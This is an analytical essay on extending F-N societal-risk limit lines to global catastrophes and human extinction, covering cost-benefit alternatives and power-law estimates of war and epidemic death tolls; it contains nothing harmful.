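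Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The altered versions support this, but reminding participants of the long term also hints at the answer the researchers may want. Even then, about half of the British participants and more than half of the Americans did not find extinction uniquely bad. The version with a good future assumes a world that is better "in every conceivable way", which no regulator can promise. In a separate American survey, the researchers asked whether a happy person coming into existence makes the world better. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral.

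People may value human survival for reasons other than the number of happy lives. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues) found in a first study that participants preferred a longer, less populous human future, such as 1 million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter one. This preference would justify a step in the limit at extinction even for someone who doesn't add up future lives, though it gives no way to calculate how large the step should be.

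Most people seem willing to accept only a modest step up in strictness. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants thought that preventing extinction deserved much more money than it gets. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but participants said it would have to be around 30% for prevention to become the highest priority. Anyone who thought extinction a million times worse than the deaths of everyone alive would have made prevention the highest priority at a far lower probability.

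### The shapes compared

The table shows how much stricter each view is than a straight line of slope −1 with the same constant C. The warning cost, the collapse threshold and the size of the collapse are the illustrative values used above.

| View | Shape of the line | 1 million killed | 99% killed | Everyone killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every death counts equally | Straight, −1 | Same | Same | Same |
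| Harm grows as the square of the toll | Straight, −2 | 1 million times stricter | 7.9 billion times | 8 billion times |
| Road-accident choices, α = 0.84 | Straight, −0.84 | 9 times more lenient | 38 times more lenient | 38 times more lenient |
| Accidents as warnings | Nearly flat, then −1 | Same | Same | Same |
| Collapse at 10% killed | Drop at the threshold | Same | 2 times stricter | 2 times stricter |
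| Posner's allowance for horror | Step at extinction | Same | Same | 3.5 times stricter |
| 10¹¹ future lives | Step at extinction | Same | Same | 13.5 times stricter |
| 10¹⁶ future lives | Step at extinction | Same | Same | 1.25 million times stricter |

The row for road accidents extends an estimate from crashes with at most six deaths, so it shows only what the estimated preferences would imply if they held at every scale. At a million deaths, only the two views that use a constant exponent other than 1 depart from the straight line. For extinction, a slope of −2 gives a limit 6,400 times stricter than one based on Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives.

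## Adding up many sources and weighing benefits

Regulators apply a limit line to one installation at a time. Whether the installation passes depends only on the worst point of its F-N curve, regardless of the installation's benefits. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that this method gives unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions. These problems already occur at ordinary death tolls, and some get worse when the line is extended to larger ones.

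### Two plants and one line

Under the limit line 0.01/N, accidents with 100 or more deaths may happen at most once in 10,000 years on average. Suppose plant A's curve lies exactly on this line from 1 to 1,000 deaths, while plant B's only possible accident kills 100 people and has a frequency of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ a year. Plant A passes, but plant B fails because its curve is above the line, by up to 10%, only between 91 and 100 deaths. Yet A causes 0.075 expected deaths a year, about seven times B's 0.011, and has a fatal accident about once a century, compared with about once every 9,000 years for B.

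Evans and Verlander propose that regulators minimise expected disutility, which means the average harm from accidents. An analyst assigns a harm u(n) to an accident that kills n people, multiplies it by the frequency f(n) of such accidents, and adds up the results:

H = f(1)u(1) + f(2)u(2) + f(3)u(3) + …

If u(n) is n, then H is the expected number of deaths. Someone strongly averse to catastrophes might set u(n) to n², which makes H about 19.9 for plant A and 1.1 for plant B, so A is still worse by a factor of 18. To rate B as worse, an official would have to believe that harm rises very sharply between 90 and 100 deaths and hardly at all elsewhere.

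Redrawing the line can't solve the problem, as Jongejan (2008) shows in *How safe is safe enough?*, a doctoral thesis on Dutch safety policy. Suppose that a plant could kill n₁ people with probability p₁ or a larger number n₂ with probability p₂, and that its total harm is just acceptable. A regulator therefore draws the limit along its curve. If the operator now eliminates the larger accident, the line allows the smaller one to happen with probability p₁ + p₂. That is the right allowance only if

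p₁u(n₁) + p₂u(n₂) = (p₁ + p₂)u(n₁)

which reduces to u(n₂) = u(n₁). The same line suits both versions of the plant only if a large accident is no worse than a small one, which hardly anyone believes.

One fault of an F-N limit line is that two systems can both just pass it yet differ in expected deaths. Extending the line to larger death tolls makes this fault worse, but slowly if the slope is −1. Høj found a 7.5-fold gap between two such systems, and this gap grows to about 23-fold when the line runs to 8 billion deaths.

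### Merging two failures into a pass

Evans and Verlander's more serious objection is that limit lines are inconsistent. Two systems that are each tolerable should also be tolerable when assessed together, and two that are each intolerable should remain intolerable.

Evans and Høj give a counterexample in which two systems each have a limit line of 1/N. One system kills 10 people with a frequency of 0.1 a year, and the other kills 100 people with a frequency of 0.01 a year, so both are exactly on the line. The combined limit is the sum of the two, 2/N, which allows 0.2 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths. The actual frequency of such accidents is 0.11 a year, or 55% of the limit.

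If both frequencies rise by half, each system exceeds its own limit by 50%, but the combined system uses 82.5% of its allowance and passes, although merging them has made nobody safer. Expected harm doesn't have this flaw, because the combined harm is the sum of the separate harms and the combined limit is the sum of the separate limits.

Companies can exploit the inconsistency. Jongejan notes that transferring flights between two airlines could change whether each airline's risk is tolerable, and that splitting a large plant into smaller legal entities could help it meet the societal risk limit. In the Netherlands, the limit on individual risk at first discouraged splitting because the new entities would have endangered each other's workers. The government dropped this protection for neighbouring plants in 2004.

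Extending the line to higher death tolls can make the inconsistency larger. Suppose nine systems each have one kind of accident, with tolls of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on up to a billion, and each system is exactly on its own line. Together they use only 12% of their combined allowance, so all nine could become eight times as dangerous and still pass when assessed together.

### Lines as screening tools

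Defenders of limit lines accept much of this criticism but reply that a line is for screening. Officials would look more closely at any result above the line, then use other methods to decide what to do.

Spouge and Skjong (2015), in *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability*, a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency, recommend treating the lines for ships as guidelines. A ship above the line offers an opportunity to reduce risk but isn't necessarily unacceptable. Lewis describes a similar practice in the oil industry, where a result above a company's line goes to senior managers, who may still approve the project. Jongejan thinks lines can be a practical way to roughly balance risks against other interests, even if nobody can derive them from a theory of rational choice.

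A uniform line is also transparent and predictable. Schaerlaekens (2025), in *Can the theory of risk evaluation and management be applied to land-use safety planning?*, compares it to a speed limit, which applies equally to racing drivers and bad drivers. Police don't have to calculate each driver's expected harm to enforce a speed limit.

This defence works for plants A and B if the screening leads to a second stage. Plant A stays below the upper line, but the duty to reduce risks still applies to it. Plant B fails the screening, but the review that follows would find that its expected deaths are low. The screening mistakes then take up some analysts' time but do little other harm.

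The defence fails where the line alone decides the outcome. Hong Kong's cut-off allows no second stage. HSE wants operators to act "almost irrespective of cost" on individual risks in the intolerable region, and a similar rule for societal risk would make plant B's operator spend heavily to remove 0.011 expected deaths a year.

Screening also needs a test that some hazards pass and others fail. The extended British line limits the chance of an event that kills everyone to about 1 in 800 billion a year, and no assessor could show convincingly that a new technology meets that limit. Every hazard that might conceivably cause extinction would therefore need further review, so the test would not help decide which to review first. A line with a flat floor instead passes the hazards with the most expected deaths.

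### Per ship, per kilometre, per tunnel

A limit line applies to a unit, such as a plant, a ship or a kilometre of road, and the choice of unit can reverse the result. The Dutch line for transporting hazardous materials was 0.01/N² for each kilometre of a route. Jongejan compares two 25-kilometre routes. On the first, every kilometre is on the line. On the second, one kilometre is at five times the limit and the rest have very little risk. The first route meets the limit and the second does not, although the second has about a fifth of the first's total risk.

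Road tunnels have the same problem. Spouge and Skjong report that Germany's limit line rises in proportion to a tunnel's length, while Austria's rises with the square root of the length, so doubling the length doubles the permitted frequency in Germany but raises it by only 41% in Austria. A line that applies to each ship, whatever its size, is too strict for large ships and too lenient for small ones. Shipping companies might replace one large ship with several small ones, each with its own allowance, which could raise the total risk.

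Regulators of chemical plants can usually ignore this problem, because plants in different towns threaten different people. A new plant in Rotterdam adds nothing to the danger for someone in Groningen. A laboratory that could start a pandemic is a danger to both, wherever it is, and so is every other such laboratory. If there are n sources, the frequency that matters to each person is the total:

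F₁(N) + F₂(N) + … + Fₙ(N) ≤ G(N)

G(N) is the limit for the whole world. Suppose G is the extended British line and 1,000 laboratories could each cause an accident that kills everyone. If they share the limit equally, each may have an annual probability of at most 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁵. If a regulator mistakenly allows each laboratory the whole limit, the total allowed probability is 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 10 expected deaths a year instead of 0.01, and it rises with each new laboratory.

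### Dividing the limit

The shares don't have to be equal. Lewis imagines a company that divides its limit equally among 30 facilities, and he mentions that it could divide the limit by size instead. Larger facilities produce more value, but he warns that managers could misuse this method to keep facilities within their limits.

Jongejan thinks the shares should ideally depend on the cost of reducing risk at each source, and that setting a uniform limit confuses efficiency with fairness. Suppose a regulator needs to cut the combined probability from two sources by 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. Each 10⁻⁹ costs $1 million to remove at the first source and $50 million at the second. Equal cuts cost $51 million, while making the whole cut at the first source costs $2 million and protects people equally well.

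Because these costs are hard to estimate, Jongejan suggests using quantities instead. He divides the yearly tonnage of each hazardous material on a route by the threshold at which European rules on major accidents apply to it, then adds the results to get a score for the route. One imaginary route carries 250,000 tonnes of LPG a year (threshold 200 tonnes) and 5,000 tonnes of chlorine (threshold 25 tonnes). Its score is 1,250 + 200 = 1,450, which is 36% of the total for six routes, so it gets 36% of a national limit of 1.5/N², or 0.54/N². Jongejan admits that the method lacks scientific rigour and says that its main purpose is to stimulate debate.

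No comparable measure exists for sources of global catastrophe. Tonnage is a poor measure of the danger from pathogens, because a vial may be as dangerous as a freezer full of samples. It is even less clear how to compare a laboratory with a nuclear arsenal.

The Dutch government can divide a national limit among Dutch plants because it has authority over all of them, but no institution has that authority over the whole world. A state that exceeded its share of a global limit would keep the benefits of the extra activity and impose most of the risk on foreigners, so it would have little reason to accept a strict share.

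Natural hazards also count toward the total. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), a cost-benefit study, assumes a combined chance of about 10⁻⁹ a year that they cause human extinction. If that is even roughly right, natural hazards alone exceed the extended British limit by a factor of about 800, leaving no allowance for human activities. A regulator would have to exclude natural hazards or choose a much higher limit, and the British limit gives no guidance on which.

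### Events that happen once

A yearly frequency describes events that recur. Engineers can count failures among thousands of dams over decades and correct their estimates, but nobody can ever use such counts to check the probability of an event that kills everyone.

Some dangerous activities also last only a short time. Suppose a laboratory plans a single experiment with a 1 in a million chance of killing a million people. The extended British line allows such an event with a frequency of 10⁻⁸ a year. If the regulator assigns the whole risk to the year of the experiment, it is 100 times over the limit. If the regulator averages the risk over a century, it is 10⁻⁸ a year and just meets the limit. The expected number of deaths is one in either case. A limit on the total probability over the life of the project would not depend on the averaging period, but someone would still have to decide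 what counts as one project.

For activities that continue indefinitely, a small yearly probability adds up. If the chance of extinction is 10⁻⁶ a year, it is about 1% over 10,000 years and 63% over a million years. Whether 10⁻⁶ a year is tolerable depends partly on how long people intend to continue the activity.

When a loss is irreversible, it can also be worth waiting for better information, even for a decision-maker who is neutral towards risk. Jongejan explains the idea, which economists call quasi-option value, with a simple choice. Suppose that an activity would bring a profit of $100 million but has a 5% chance of causing a permanent loss of $1 billion. Going ahead now is worth $50 million on average:

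0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (100 − 1,000) = 50

Suppose a study could establish whether the activity is harmful, but the delay would reduce the profit to $90 million. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 90, or $85.5 million, because the decision-maker would cancel the activity if the study found it harmful. The activity is worth starting today, but waiting is worth more. Delay has this advantage only if there is a realistic prospect of learning something. Comparing the activity with a limit line leaves out that prospect because it uses only today's estimate.

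### Benefits and alternatives

A fixed line treats a useful activity and a useless one alike. Suppose a vaccine programme saves 1,000 lives a year and has a 1 in a million chance each year of releasing a pathogen that kills a million people. It would cause one expected death a year, and the probability of the accident is 100 times above the extended British line. Another programme produces nothing of value but has only a 5 × 10⁻⁹ chance each year of causing the same accident, so it passes. A regulator who followed the line would close the first programme, at an expected net loss of 999 lives a year, and let the second continue.

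Such comparisons call for caution. The people the vaccines save may not be the people the pathogen would kill, and a programme's supporters have an incentive to exaggerate its benefits. Officials also need to consider alternatives, since a programme that saves 1,000 lives is still unacceptable if a safer method would save as many.

Schaerlaekens argues that a risk is acceptable only in comparison with the alternatives. Planners pay attention to land where the yearly risk of irreversible harm is about 1 in 100 million, while HSE's limit for workers is 1 in 1,000. The figures differ because keeping new houses away from a chemical plant costs little, whereas making dangerous jobs much safer may cost a great deal. The strict planning figure is therefore a poor guide for any hazard that is expensive to avoid.

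When Dutch authorities applied their industrial line to Schiphol airport, it greatly exceeded the line. Spouge and Skjong conclude that the line didn't apply to airports, not that Schiphol was unacceptable. One way to allow for benefits is to adjust the line's height. A British government committee scaled its limits for ports by the tonnage of hazardous cargo, as a rough measure of economic value, and one oil and gas company uses the value of its assets. Neither method would be easy to apply to research, whose value may be unknown for decades.

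Cost-benefit analysis needs no limit line, because it compares the costs of reducing a risk directly with the benefits. Many governments estimate a "value of preventing a fatality", which is the amount that people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one death averted. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends wider use of such values. Spouge and Skjong calculate a value of about $7 million for shipping. At that value, halving a 1 in a million yearly chance of a million deaths is worth up to $3.5 million a year, because it saves half an expected death a year.

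The result still depends on value judgements. Jongejan compared five Dutch cost-benefit studies of health and safety and found that they used different measures of health and discount rates between 1% and 7%. A discount rate gives later effects less weight, so at 4% a year, a death a century from now counts about one fiftieth as much as a death today. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* uses a rate of zero in its main calculation, on the grounds that all generations matter equally, and finds that a higher rate makes prevention less valuable.

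Catastrophe aversion can also be expressed in money, and Høj shows that a steep slope then leads to very large costs. If one death costs 7 million Swiss francs and harm grows as the square of the toll, an accident with 1,000 deaths costs 7 trillion francs. He puts yearly world output at less than 100 trillion. The same formula gives a cost of more than 70,000 years of world output for a million deaths. Høj recommends estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents individually and adding them to the cost.

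### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that cost-benefit analysis can break down for the worst catastrophes. His "dismal theorem" concerns how much consumption people should give up today to have a little more in a future that might be ruined.

Economists commonly assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth c⁻ᶯ, where c is the level of consumption and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people become richer. If η is 2, each tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra unit 100 times more valuable. The expected value of an extra unit is the sum of its values at each level of consumption, each multiplied by the probability of that level. This sum is finite if each further tenfold fall is more than 100 times less likely than the one before.

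Weitzman pointed out that people don't know the true spread of possible outcomes and have to estimate it from limited data. Under standard assumptions, this leaves a "fat tail", in which the probabilities of deeper and deeper falls in consumption shrink too slowly for the expected loss to stay finite. This implies that people should be willing to pay any amount to protect the future. Weitzman didn't recommend this, and made the answer finite by setting a lower bound on consumption, but the answer then depends heavily on where the bound is.

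William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and the value of extra consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, which implies that people would pay unlimited sums to avoid tiny chances of ruin. Robert Pindyck showed that if the value of extra consumption has a maximum, a fat tail doesn't necessarily justify more spending than a thin one.

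Taken literally, the theorem means that no frequency is low enough for some catastrophes. Officials couldn't apply such a ban, because almost every policy, including doing nothing, has some tiny chance of ending in one. If only the deaths of people now alive count, the problem disappears, since no event can kill more than 8 billion of them. With an upper bound on harm, the frequency limit depends on how bad the worst outcome is, and people disagree about how bad extinction would be.

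Another response is to stop using averages. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) notes that expected utility may be undefined when the tail is fat, while a quantile always exists. Under a quantile rule, a regulator might judge a policy by the death toll it has only a 0.1% chance of exceeding in a year. But a 1 in a million chance of extinction has no effect on that toll, so the rule leaves out extinction for much the same reason as a frequency floor.

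### Several catastrophes at once

Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, asked how much a society should pay when it faces several threats. In their basic model each catastrophe destroys part of the world's consumption, and society can eliminate a threat by giving up a fixed share of consumption permanently. Let wᵢ be the largest share that it would pay to eliminate threat i alone, and τᵢ the share that this actually costs. With η equal to 2, the benefit and the cost become

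Bᵢ = 1/(1 − wᵢ) − 1 and Kᵢ = 1/(1 − τᵢ) − 1

Society should avert the set of threats that gives the highest value of (1 + the sum of the benefits) divided by the product of the (1 + Kᵢ) terms, where Kᵢ is the cost of averting threat i. The costs multiply because each project takes a share of income that the others have already reduced.

Suppose society faces three identical threats and would pay up to 20% of its consumption to eliminate any one of them. If eliminating each threat costs 15% of consumption, each project is worthwhile on its own.

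| Threats eliminated | Sum of benefits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.063 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.084 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.075 |

The best choice is to eliminate two of the threats and accept the third, although all three are equally dangerous. A fixed limit would treat them alike. In this model, the tolerable risk from one hazard depends on the other hazards and on the cost of removing them.

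The interaction matters only when the projects are expensive. If each cost 0.1% of consumption, society should eliminate all three risks, and judging each project separately would lead to the same decision. Many precautions against pandemics or laboratory accidents would cost far less than 15% of world consumption, so the interaction is a weak objection to judging them one at a time.

### What governments should pay

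Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2025) that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes than governments now undertake. They don't rely on the value of future generations. They say that argument would also require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, which democratic governments couldn't accept.

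The lives of the present generation alone can justify large spending on preventing catastrophes. Suppose a programme reduces the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 328 million Americans by 1 in 10,000. It saves about 33,000 lives on average. Spouge and Skjong give $9.1 million as the value of preventing a fatality in US road transport. At that value, the programme is worth about $300 billion.

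A government that follows this method keeps reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost more than $9.1 million per expected death averted. The tolerable frequency therefore depends on the cost of precautions. The government may have to reduce the risk far below an extended limit line if precautions are cheap, but it may stop above the line if they are very expensive.

A government that counts only its own citizens will do too little to reduce global risks. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if officials valued every life equally, eliminating a risk for everyone would be worth about 24 times as much as eliminating it for Americans alone. Each country would also gain if the others paid for prevention, so the lack of a world authority is a problem for this method as well as for dividing up a limit.

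The calculation also needs the probability of catastrophe and an estimate of how much the programme would reduce it. If the programme reduces that probability by 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, it is worth $30 billion instead of $300 billion. *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction* (Bedford, 2013) lists the large uncertainty about F-N curves as one of the two main obstacles to ranking them.

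## Estimating how often million-death events occur

Epidemics and wars have killed a million people often enough that we can estimate how frequently they do so from the historical record, without extending the F-N curve. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. By its middle estimates, 18 killed a million or more, eight of them since 1800. Covid-19, which had only just begun when the list was compiled, raises the number since 1800 to nine. That is about one every 25 years, or 0.04 a year, which is four million times the frequency that the extended British line allows.

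The number of million-death events depends on how a single event is defined. The plague pandemic that began in 1855 lasted until 1960 and killed about 18.5 million people, while the Asian flu killed 2 million in two years. Each counts as one event on an F-N curve.

Extrapolation starts at larger tolls, such as a billion deaths or everyone, and with hazards that have no record, such as engineered pathogens.

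### Why a straight line is tempting

For many kinds of disaster, the observed frequency roughly follows a power law:

F(N) = A / N^b

This is the formula for a limit line, but here A and b are estimated instead of chosen as policy. If the known events lie close to a straight line of slope −b from 1,000 deaths to a million, an analyst can extend that line to a billion.

The practice has a theoretical defence. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who studied wars in the first half of the 20th century, found that one formula described both small and large wars. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* explains that this pattern implies rare catastrophic wars are not fundamentally different, statistically, from common smaller ones. If that is right, data on small wars are evidence about large ones.

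The slope is the curve's most important feature. When b is below 1, the largest events cause most of the expected deaths, and the average toll keeps jumping upwards as new extremes occur. Such a curve also falls more slowly than the British limit line. A hazard with b = 0.5 that exactly meets the line at 100 deaths has 100 times the limit frequency at a million deaths.

### Wars

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) tested Richardson's claims on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Battle deaths ranged from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16,634,907 in the Second World War. A power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. The 95 wars began 1.91 years apart on average.

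Clauset's exponent of 1.53 corresponds to a slope of −0.53 on an F-N graph. The exponent describes the chance that a war kills exactly x people, which falls as 1/x^1.53. Summing the chances of all tolls of N or more gives a curve that falls as 1/N^0.53. Using 1.53 as the slope would make the frequency fall by an extra factor of ten with each tenfold rise in deaths.

These figures imply that a war with a million or more battle deaths occurs about once every 50 years. Clauset estimates a 43% chance per century of a war at least as large as the Second World War.

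Clauset's calculation assumes that the process producing wars has not changed. Nineteen wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths began between 1823 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003, which many scholars read as a lasting shift towards peace. Clauset simulated histories with no such shift and found a period at least as quiet in 62% of them. The post-war pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years before a statistician could distinguish it from luck. With so few large wars, the data also cannot establish that the risk has stayed constant. A University of Oslo blog post that uses the same data reaches partly different conclusions.

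Clauset has also extrapolated to a war with a billion battle deaths, 60 times as many as in the Second World War. According to Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, he forecasts a median wait of 1,339 years, with a 5% chance of waiting less than 400 years and a 95% chance of waiting less than 11,000. Battle deaths exclude civilians, so a war on this scale would need armies far larger than any in history, or weapons whose victims the data exclude.

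*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) looks for the mechanism behind the line. It compares battle deaths in each year of a conflict with deaths in the year before, for conflicts between 1946 and 2008. In 44% of cases the number did not change, partly because the data often spread a total evenly over several years. In the rest, a tenfold or even hundredfold rise was about as likely as a fall by the same factor. A model built from these year-to-year changes reproduces the sizes of civil wars. With more intense fighting but the same pattern of changes, it also closely reproduces the sizes of wars between states over the past 200 years. Models without escalation produce too few large wars.

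Repeated multiplication could plausibly explain a straight line, because it works the same way at every scale. But Clauset and colleagues also found that civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very large, which limits their size. They found no such tendency in wars between states, although they had only 18 such wars that lasted more than a year. Their data would not show a tendency that begins only at 50 million deaths.

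### Epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb fitted a curve to the 25 epidemics in their list with more than about 200,000 deaths. They estimate a tail parameter of 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, which gives the curve a slope of −1/1.62, or −0.62. A power law with a slope shallower than −1 and no upper limit has an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because no epidemic can kill more people than are alive.

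To deal with this, they stretch the scale of deaths so that the world's population, 7.7 billion in 2020, moves to infinity. They fit the tail on the stretched scale and convert the result back. This gives an average toll of 20.1 million for epidemics above 200,000 deaths, compared with 13.9 million for those that actually happened. They argue that the historical average is too low because a short record probably misses the worst possible events.

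Historical tolls are unreliable, so they repeated the fit on 10,000 copies of the data, varying each toll at random by up to 20%. The parameter stayed above 1 every time. Leaving out between one and seven epidemics at random did not change the conclusion either. But 20% is a small error for historical tolls. Their table gives a range of 25 million to 100 million deaths for the Plague of Justinian, and 17 million to 100 million for the Spanish flu.

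Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, showed that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve, fits the same 72 epidemics. On an F-N graph, a log-normal curve looks nearly straight over a wide range but bends steadily downwards, and the distribution's average is finite. Corral generated artificial epidemics from a log-normal distribution, ran Cirillo and Taleb's tests on them, and got almost the same results as with the real data. A power law adequately described the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than 350,000 deaths, but the log-normal fitted significantly better when he included smaller ones.

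The choice between a log-normal curve and a power law makes little difference at a million deaths but a large difference at higher tolls. Using Corral's figures, the log-normal curve predicts that about 21% of listed epidemics would kill at least a million people, and the power law predicts about 18%. The actual share is 25%. At 8 billion deaths, the log-normal curve gives 0.03% and the power law 0.8%, a 24-fold difference, and the listed epidemics can't show which is more accurate.

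In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues used a larger record of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They ended the record in 1945 because vaccines and effective treatments changed how later epidemics ended. They measured each epidemic's intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population, rather than its total deaths. The tail of the intensity distribution has a slope of −0.71, and this shape held across diseases and centuries, although the number of new epidemics a year varied ninefold.

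They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu, which killed 5.7 people per 1,000 each year, now has a 0.25% chance of occurring in any year, or once in 400 years. Around 1918, the estimate was once in 91 years. Covid-19 had an intensity of 0.33 per 1,000, which they would expect once in 59 years. But the fit describes epidemics that ran without modern countermeasures. If Covid-19 would have killed eight times as many people without them, as modelling suggested for some countries, its estimated frequency falls to once in 209 years.

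Their results can't be plotted directly on an F-N graph, because an epidemic with a low intensity can still kill many people if it lasts for decades. For an epidemic that kills a million people within a year, in a world of 8 billion, their formula gives a frequency of roughly once in 30 years. This is close to the frequency from counting events in Cirillo and Taleb's list.

| Fit | Events in the tail | Slope | Frequency remaining after a tenfold rise |
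|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset, wars | 51 wars above 7,061 battle deaths | −0.53 | 30% |
| Cirillo and Taleb, epidemics | 25 above 200,000 deaths | −0.62 | 24% |
| Corral's power law, epidemics | 43 above 33,000 deaths | −0.34 | 45% |
| Marani and colleagues, epidemics | Intensity, not deaths | −0.71 | 19% |
| British limit line, for comparison | None | −1 | 10% |

Every fitted slope is shallower than −1. If these curves continue, the gap between the actual frequency and the British limit widens as the toll rises.

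### Extending the curve to extinction

The economist Hanson (2007) argued in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* that the curves for wars and earthquakes have such shallow slopes that they predict most of the expected harm will come from events that kill most people on Earth. For example, if every war above 8 billion deaths on Clauset's curve is counted as killing everyone, war would kill about 3 million people a year on average, and about 80% of those deaths would come from wars that kill more than a billion people.

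The extrapolation is hard to believe for earthquakes because no fault is long enough to shake every continent at once, so the curve must bend downward well before it reaches most of humanity. War has no such obvious physical limit, but Hanson distinguishes killing most people from killing everyone. The more people vary in how well they withstand a disaster, the further its severity must exceed the level that kills most of them before it kills them all.

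Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, calculated a yearly probability of extinction from bioweapons in this way. They called the method "naive power law extrapolation". For terrorism they took a slope of −0.5 and assumed one biological attack a year:

(5 billion)^−0.5 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵

They then assumed that one in ten attacks with more than 5 billion deaths would lead to extinction, which gives an extinction risk of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year. For war, they used a slope of −0.41 and one war every two years. They assumed that bioweapons would cause the deaths in a tenth of wars with more than 5 billion deaths, and that a tenth of those wars would lead to extinction, which gives a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

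The estimate for terrorism is based on very little data. Only one of the 42 cited bioterrorism incidents killed anyone, the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which caused five deaths. Extrapolating from five deaths to 5 billion extends the line by a factor of a billion. The formula also treats every attack as killing at least one person, and using only the attacks that did would reduce the estimate about 40-fold.

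One of their other two methods multiplies the chance that research on dangerous pathogens causes a pandemic by a guess that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would be an existential catastrophe, which gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁷ a year. The other uses a 2008 survey of conference participants, whose median estimate was a 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of more than 10,000, and even the lowest is about 13,000 times the extended British limit for an event that kills everyone.

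Other curves give a very different answer. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, an online analysis of conflict deaths, fitted many types of distribution to the tail and found that the median yearly probability of extinction among the best fits was zero. This doesn't prove that war can't cause extinction, because a curve with a maximum below the world's population gives zero by construction, just as a power law always gives some positive number.

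### What breaks the line

A power law has no upper limit, so Clauset's curve, taken literally, predicts a war with 80 billion battle deaths about once in 20,000 years. An analyst has to decide how to treat predicted wars that would kill more people than exist, and that decision, rather than the historical record, largely determines the estimate for extinction. Counting them all as extinctions gives a probability of extinction by war of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ a year. Cirillo and Taleb instead stretch the scale so that the death of everyone lies at infinity, which gives it a probability of zero whatever the data.

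The mechanism can also change along the curve. Killing the last few thousand people is a different problem from killing 5 billion in connected cities, because a disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and outpace any countermeasures. A 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, notes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans across the wide range of environments in which they live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Millett and Snyder-Beattie add that a pathogen which kills its hosts quickly often spreads less well, so natural selection may work against the worst combination of traits. These obstacles bend the curve downwards. But biotechnology might let someone combine traits that evolution keeps apart, in which case a curve fitted to natural epidemics would be far too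 low.

The rate at which disasters start can also change, even if the distribution of their sizes stays the same. Marani and colleagues estimate that if environmental change triples the rate at which new diseases emerge, an epidemic like the Spanish flu would occur about once in 127 years instead of once in 400. In an earlier conference abstract, they estimated the recurrence time of a pandemic that kills most of humanity at under 12,000 years, assuming that a vaccine takes a year to arrive. A faster vaccine would change that estimate even if the pathogens stayed the same.

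The slope is uncertain because there are few data points, and a small error in it matters more the further the line is extended. Slopes within one standard error of Cirillo and Taleb's estimate range from −0.47 to −0.91. On a straight line from a million deaths to 8 billion, the frequency falls by a factor of 67 with the shallower slope and about 3,500 with the steeper one.

The historical record is also missing epidemics. Only 12 of Cirillo and Taleb's 72 epidemics began before 1500, and none falls between 737 and 1331, though epidemics surely occurred during those six centuries. Chroniclers were more likely to record a disaster that emptied cities than one that killed 5,000 people in a province. If the record is missing more small epidemics than large ones, the fitted curve is too shallow and overstates the share of epidemics that become very large. But missing epidemics of any size also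 make the estimated frequency of epidemics too low, so the two errors partly offset each other at high death tolls.

Geology provides a longer record for some hazards. Mani, Erwin and Johnson (2023), in *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, give NASA's estimates that an asteroid 1 kilometre across hits the Earth about once in 700,000 years, one of 5 kilometres once in 30 million years, and one of 10 kilometres once in 100 million years. Astronomers can also search for asteroids before they hit, and by 2010 they had found over 90% of the near-Earth objects larger than a kilometre.

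Turning this curve of impact sizes into an F-N curve requires estimating how many people each impact would kill, which depends mostly on how far crops fail and how well countries trade and share food. Volcanoes raise the same difficulty. Mani and colleagues cite ice-core evidence that eruptions the size of Tambora in 1815 may occur about once in 625 years. In one model, a similar eruption in the tropics would now cool the Earth's surface up to 60% more than Tambora did, because greenhouse warming has changed the circulation of the atmosphere and oceans. Eruptions may therefore kill a million people more often than they used to, even if they are no more frequent.

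### What human survival shows

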